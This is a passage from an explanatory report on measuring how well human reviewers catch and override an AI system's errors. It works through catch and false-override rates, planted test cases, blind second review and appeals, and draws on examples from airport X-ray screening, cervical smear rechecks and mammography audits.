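The term (1 − e)f appears in both lines because every false override turns a correct output into an error. The table compares two invented reviewers who each handle 10,000 outputs from an AI that is wrong 8 percent of the time.

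| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (c) | 60% | 30% |
| False override rate (f) | 2% | 4.61% |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 480 | 240 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 184 | 424 |
| Override rate | 6.64% | 6.64% |
| Errors left after review | 504 (5.04%) | 984 (9.84%) |

Without review there would be 800 errors. Reviewer A reduces that number to 504 and Reviewer B increases it to 984, but both make 664 overrides, so a manager who knows only the number of overrides can't tell which reviewer reduces errors.

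If the organisation knows the AI's error rate, e, it can put an upper limit on the catch rate, c, which can't exceed the override rate divided by e. If 8 percent of the AI's outputs are wrong, a reviewer who overrides 0.5 percent of outputs catches at most one error in 16. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a conceptual paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the error rate, and argues that a person who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it.

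Whether a reviewer reduces errors also depends on how often the AI is wrong. A reviewer reduces them only if the AI's error rate, e, is greater than f/(c + f), which for Reviewer A is 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2 percent. Suppose a new version of the AI is wrong only 1 percent of the time and Reviewer A's two rates stay the same. After her review, 2.38 percent of the decisions are wrong, more than twice as many as without review. Her employer should therefore measure her rates again after a major update.

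When there are more than two possible answers, the formulas overcount catches, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. Only overrides that end in the right answer should count as catches.

### Planted errors

The quickest way to estimate c is to slip outputs known to be wrong into the ordinary queue. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the estimate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 72 percent. If they catch 120 of 200, the interval narrows to about 53 to 67 percent. The organisation also has to include outputs it knows are right, both to estimate f and because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

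A refusal planted to test reviewers must never reach a real patient. An insurer could use old cases with altered names and have the software withdraw each case as soon as the reviewer decides.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases, for instance because the dates look odd or the wording is clumsier than the AI's. They will then catch the planted errors and go on missing the others. The AI's past mistakes make more natural test cases, but the organisation knows about them only because somebody noticed them, so they are probably easier to catch than its other mistakes.

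Planted errors can overstate the catch rate even if nobody recognises them, because reviewers may struggle with the same cases as the AI. Suppose half of all cases are easy and half are hard:

| Cases | AI's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 20% |
| Hard | 14% | 60% |
| Average | 8% | 40% |

If the insurer plants errors evenly across both halves, the reviewer catches 60 percent of them. The insurer would then expect 3.2 percent of all outputs to be errors that slip through (8 percent × 40 percent). The true figure is 4.4 percent (the average of 2 percent × 20 percent and 14 percent × 60 percent). It is higher because seven of every eight AI errors are in the hard cases, where the reviewer misses more, so the reviewer catches only 45 percent of the AI's real errors.

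In the formula Ghanem uses, the extra 1.2 percentage points are the covariance between the AI's chance of making an error and the reviewer's chance of missing it. He also divides the true figure by the expected one, which gives about 1.4 here. A result of 1 would mean that the AI and the reviewer fail independently. An organisation that knows where its AI tends to fail can reduce this bias by planting most of the errors there.

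### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another qualified person judges finished cases without seeing the AI's output or the first reviewer's decision. The organisation should draw separate random samples of overrides and agreements, because the AI errors that reviewers missed are all among the agreements.

Reviewer A overrode 664 outputs and accepted 9,336. Suppose a second reviewer checks 200 of the overrides and finds 145 justified, then checks 600 of the accepted outputs and finds 21 wrong. Scaled up to all the outputs, this gives about 481 errors caught and 327 missed, so Reviewer A's catch rate, c, is 481/808, or 60 percent. The other 183 overrides were mistakes, out of 9,192 correct outputs, so her rate of mistaken overrides, f, is 2 percent. Both estimates match her true rates, but c is quite uncertain. Finding 21 errors in 600 cases is compatible with a true error rate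 between 2.3 and 5.3 percent among the outputs she accepted, so her catch rate could be from 49 to 69 percent, even if the count of justified overrides is exact.

If the second reviewer finds no errors in 300 accepted outputs, the organisation can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of accepted outputs are wrong. (As in the calculation for Utah's prescription renewals, 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 5 percent.) But this is weak evidence that the first reviewer catches errors. Suppose the AI is wrong in only 100 of 10,000 cases and she catches 20 of those. The other 80 are among nearly 10,000 accepted outputs, and a sample of 300 will contain none of them about 9 percent of the time.

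The method also depends on the second reviewer being right. Suppose he misjudges 3 percent of the cases he sees. If he checked everything Reviewer A accepted, he would wrongly mark as errors about 270 of the roughly 9,000 correct outputs, and he would recognise about 310 of her 320 real misses. Her estimated catch rate would fall from 60 to 45 percent.

The organisation can have two specialists judge each sampled case separately and ask a third to settle any differences. Some cases will stay arguable, so it can calculate the catch rate with and without them. If the rate changes a great deal, the organisation should clarify what counts as an error before relying on the rate. Specialists who trained together may also share a mistaken belief, so their agreement doesn't prove them right.

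### Why appeals are a poor substitute

An overturn rate isn't an error rate, as the insurers' and platforms' figures showed, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of them and the insurer reverses 80, an overturn rate of 80 percent. Even if it decided every appeal correctly, nobody has checked the other 900 refusals. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8 percent, if those 900 were all right, to 98 percent, if they were all wrong.

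A random sample narrows this range. If independent specialists examine 300 of the 900 unappealed refusals and find 30 wrong, about 90 of the 900 are probably wrong. Adding the 80 reversals gives about 170 wrong refusals in 1,000, or 17 percent, with a likely range of roughly 14 to 21 percent.

Appeals can't be used to estimate how often reviewers wrongly overrule an AI's recommendation to refuse treatment, because patients have no reason to appeal an approval. Appeals can also make reviewers look better or worse than they are. A reviewer who handles requests from a hospital with a full-time appeals team will have more of her refusals reversed than an equally careful colleague whose patients rarely appeal.

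### Planted weapons in airport scans

Airports have planted errors in routine work for decades. Their method, threat image projection, shows the person at the X-ray machine a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife as if it were in a passenger's bag. Under European Commission (2023) rules, the screener gets no warning, but she learns from the software afterwards that it was a test, whether or not she reacted to the image. Some systems show a complete image of a bag with a weapon inside, and a screener should not see the same one again within 12 months. The software keeps each person's results for at least a year, and the national authority has to check that the images are realistic and up to date.

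The European Commission amended its aviation-security rules in 2025, including those on staff training and certification. Britain also still uses the method. The Department for Transport updated its list of approved image libraries, *Threat image projection (TIP) library software* (2025), in December 2025.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. They wanted to know how many images a fair individual score requires. A score's reliability is the share of the variation between screeners that comes from real differences between them, with the rest due to chance. If a test has reliability r and someone makes it k times as long, its reliability becomes

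kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This standard formula fitted the researchers' data well. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, took about 125 images per screener on average. Testing experts recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone's job. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 images, and reaching 0.9 took 481. In the last six months of the study, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any screener had seen.

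Most organisations would struggle to collect that many tests for each reviewer. If an insurer's doctor reviewed 500 proposed refusals a year and 3 percent were planted, about the same share as at the airport, she would see only 15 planted cases a year and need more than eight years to reach 125. The insurer could still measure its 20 doctors as a group. Together they would see 300 planted cases a year, and if they caught 180, the interval for the group's catch rate would be about 54 to 65 percent.

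Scores on the planted images predicted how well screeners found real objects. The airport sent people through the checkpoint with hidden weapons in nearly 1,200 covert tests, and screeners found 79 percent of the weapons. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners did better on the planted images than in the covert tests, so a score of 90 percent doesn't mean that a screener finds 90 percent of real weapons.

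The quality of the images may explain part of that gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a weapon in an open tray or one that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws may pay less attention to the weapons.

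Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms because the software didn't separate them from bags that screeners rejected for other reasons, such as a large bottle of water. If only hits are counted, screeners can score higher by being more suspicious. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which gives them a reason to press the button whenever they are in doubt.

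The X-ray machines in that study did not detect explosives automatically. An airport whose software marks suspicious areas needs to plant some weapons that the software marks and some that it misses. It also needs to include harmless bags that the software wrongly marks, to measure how often screeners raise false alarms on them.

### Second looks at cervical smears

US laboratories that examine cervical smears combine second review, workload limits and individual tests. Cytotechnologists, specialists in examining cells, check each slide for signs of cancer or of changes that may lead to it. Federal rules require a qualified colleague to re-examine at least 10 percent of the cases cytotechnologists call negative, before the patients get their results. In March 2016, the Wadsworth Center (2016), New York State's public-health laboratory, proposed a standard under which these cases should be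 a random selection that also includes patients at higher risk of cervical cancer.

Suppose a cytotechnologist examines 16,000 slides a year, of which 480 are abnormal, and she misses 48 of those. A random tenth of her negatives would contain only about five of the 48. If the laboratory adds slides from high-risk patients to the recheck, it will find more errors, but it can estimate her overall error rate only if it keeps the results for the random sample separate. The recheck also isn't blind, because the colleague doing it knows that someone has already called every slide negative.

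If a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory must also re-examine any of her negative slides from the previous five years that are still available. Each year, it must count how often re-examination changed a negative result and how often a smear result differed from that of a later tissue sample.

No one may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, and the rules forbid using this maximum as a performance target. The supervisor must set a limit for each cytotechnologist, based partly on re-examination of her work, and reassess it at least every six months. In August 2026 the Wadsworth Center (2026) proposed a stricter limit for New York of 80 cervical slides, spread over at least eight hours. Insurers and platforms have no comparable rule linking a reviewer's maximum workload to her measured accuracy.

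Everyone who examines smears must also take a proficiency test every year. The standard test has long consisted of ten slides with a pass mark of 90 percent. With so few slides, someone who classifies only 80 percent correctly would still pass 38 percent of the time if all slides counted equally, though the actual scoring is stricter about dangerous misses. The test also takes place under exam conditions, so it measures what people can do when they know they are being checked. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), sanctions against a laboratory can include losing its permission to test smears and its Medicare and Medicaid payments for them.

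Laboratories started using software to pick out suspicious areas of a slide more than 20 years ago, and regulators responded by allowing more slides per day. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reported in 2010 that the FDA had set a limit of 200 slides a day for the first such device, approved in 2003, and 170 for one that followed five years later. The limit for slides that need a full manual examination is still 100. In an eight-hour day, 100 slides leave 4 minutes 48 seconds for each, and 200 leave 2 minutes 24 seconds. The higher limit makes sense if the cytotechnologist only has to check a few areas, but she may never see abnormal cells that the software misses. The colleague who re-examines the slide should therefore look at all of it.

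### What happened to the women whose mammograms looked normal?

Mammography has the most developed system for comparing readers' decisions with later outcomes. The federal standards in eCFR's *Quality standards* (2026) apply to everyone involved in producing, processing or interpreting mammograms. Clinics have to follow up every positive result and compare the radiologist's report with the laboratory's findings. They must analyse the results for each radiologist as well as for the whole clinic, as I-O Trak's *What data are facilities responsible for collecting and reviewing?*, a software vendor's guide, explains. The required measures include:

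- Positive predictive value: the share of patients with a positive mammogram who receive a diagnosis of breast cancer within a year.
- Cancer detection rate: the number of cancers found for every 1,000 patients screened.
- Recall rate: the share of screened patients whom the radiologist calls back for more images.

Suppose a radiologist reads 2,000 women's screening mammograms in a year, recalls 200 of the women and finds cancer in ten. Her recall rate is 10 percent, and she finds five cancers per 1,000 women. If 12 of the women screened had cancer, she caught 83 percent of the cases. If 20 did, she caught half. The clinic cannot tell from these figures which is true, because that depends on what happened to the women she did not recall. A clinic must review the earlier images when it learns that one of those women has cancer, but it may not learn of a diagnosis made at another hospital.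 Linking its records to a cancer registry would find more of these cases.

Ten cancers are also too few to judge a single radiologist by, because chance alone could move the number anywhere between about 4 and 16 in a typical year.

A clinic that uses AI to read mammograms can do this audit only if it records the AI's result and the radiologist's decision separately, because the final reports alone combine the AI's performance with the radiologists'. Suppose the clinic learns of 50 cancers among the women it screened last year. The AI flagged 44 of them and missed six, and the radiologists recalled three of those six women. The radiologists caught 50 percent of the cancers the AI missed, but with only six cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 81 percent. Clinics would have to pool data from several years or many sites to learn how well radiologists catch the cancers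 the AI misses.

The National Academies' *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005) described how inspectors checked that each clinic had a system for recording outcomes, and how regulators could fine a clinic or suspend its certificate. Confirming that a clinic has such a system doesn't show whether its radiologists perform well.

### Has testing made reviewers better?

There is little evidence that these tests improve performance. At the European airport, screeners caught a growing share of the planted images over four years. They may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. A screener who saw planted images at the average rate for all four years would have seen about 2,760, drawn from two libraries of roughly 1,000 each. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images each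 year, but screeners would still have seen many of them more than once.

Planted images probably help screeners somewhat. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and planted images make weapons appear more often. They also give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales found that screeners had improved after a year of computer-based training that adjusted its difficulty to each person. That supports training, which an employer could assign based on test results, but it doesn't show that testing alone helps.

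The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, became less optimistic about what it could learn from planted threat images. Its web page *Threat Image Projection*, archived in 2009, stated that the tests helped the TSA evaluate individual screeners and shape its training. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the airports' data were incomplete for every year from 2009 to 2014 and that the TSA had not analysed them nationally. After analysing several months of national data, the TSA concluded in 2017 that planted images kept screeners vigilant but were little help in designing training.

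The same audit described a more serious problem with one of the TSA's covert-testing programmes. In 2015 the agency found that the programme's pass rates were unreliable and probably overstated screeners' performance, so it hired a contractor to run independent tests. An insurer or hospital that tests its own reviewers has a similar reason to let an outsider repeat some of the tests.

FDA (2023) strengthened the outcome audit for mammography so that feedback would improve radiologists' interpretations, but that aim isn't evidence that the change worked. The effect of national rules is also hard to measure, because they leave no comparable group of untested clinics or laboratories. An insurer could get better evidence by introducing planted cases for a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and having outside specialists check samples of both groups' ordinary decisions six months later.

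### Indicators, and how people can game them

An organisation can use these methods to check independence, standing and expertise separately. Each indicator becomes less reliable once someone's pay or reputation depends on it.

| Condition | Indicator | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Catch rate and false override rate on test cases, with and without the AI | Managers choose easy cases; reviewers share the answers |
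| Standing | Share of overrides that take effect; time until somebody acts on a reported fault | Managers talk reviewers out of overrides before they record them |
| Independence | Catch rate for errors that save the employer money, compared with errors that cost it money | Managers make the first kind of test error easier to spot |

To measure expertise, an organisation should report the two rates together. Ghanem warns that people can learn a fixed set of test cases, so the organisation should keep the set confidential and replace it regularly. Testing reviewers without the AI as well would show whether they are losing the ability to judge cases themselves.

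Standing is harder to measure, because a reviewer who sees an error and lets it pass looks the same in the records as one who never noticed it. An employer can compare how reviewers perform in an exam and in their daily work. Suppose they catch 40 of 50 errors in an exam, where overriding has no consequences for them, but only 25 of 50 similar errors at work. They evidently know enough to catch more, so something about the job is stopping them, perhaps a lack of time or a fear of their manager. A button that lets them register a doubt confidentially, without changing the decision, would help to separate these causes. If they register many doubts but seldom override, the employer should look first at the consequences they face for overriding.

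The share of overrides that take effect can mislead on its own. It will be close to 100 percent in an office where reviewers override only when they are sure their manager agrees. The log should also include overrides that a reviewer started and then withdrew, though it may still miss those that managers discourage in conversation.

To check independence, an insurer could plant 50 wrong refusals and 50 wrong approvals among the AI decisions its doctors review. If the doctors catch 20 of the refusals and 40 of the approvals, they may have come to favour decisions that save the company money, or the wrong refusals may simply be harder to spot. Giving the same 100 cases to specialists who don't work for the insurer would help show which. If the specialists catch both kinds equally often, the difference probably comes from the doctors' working conditions. Somebody outside the claims department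 should choose the cases, because a manager who wants a balanced result can get one by planting obviously wrong refusals.
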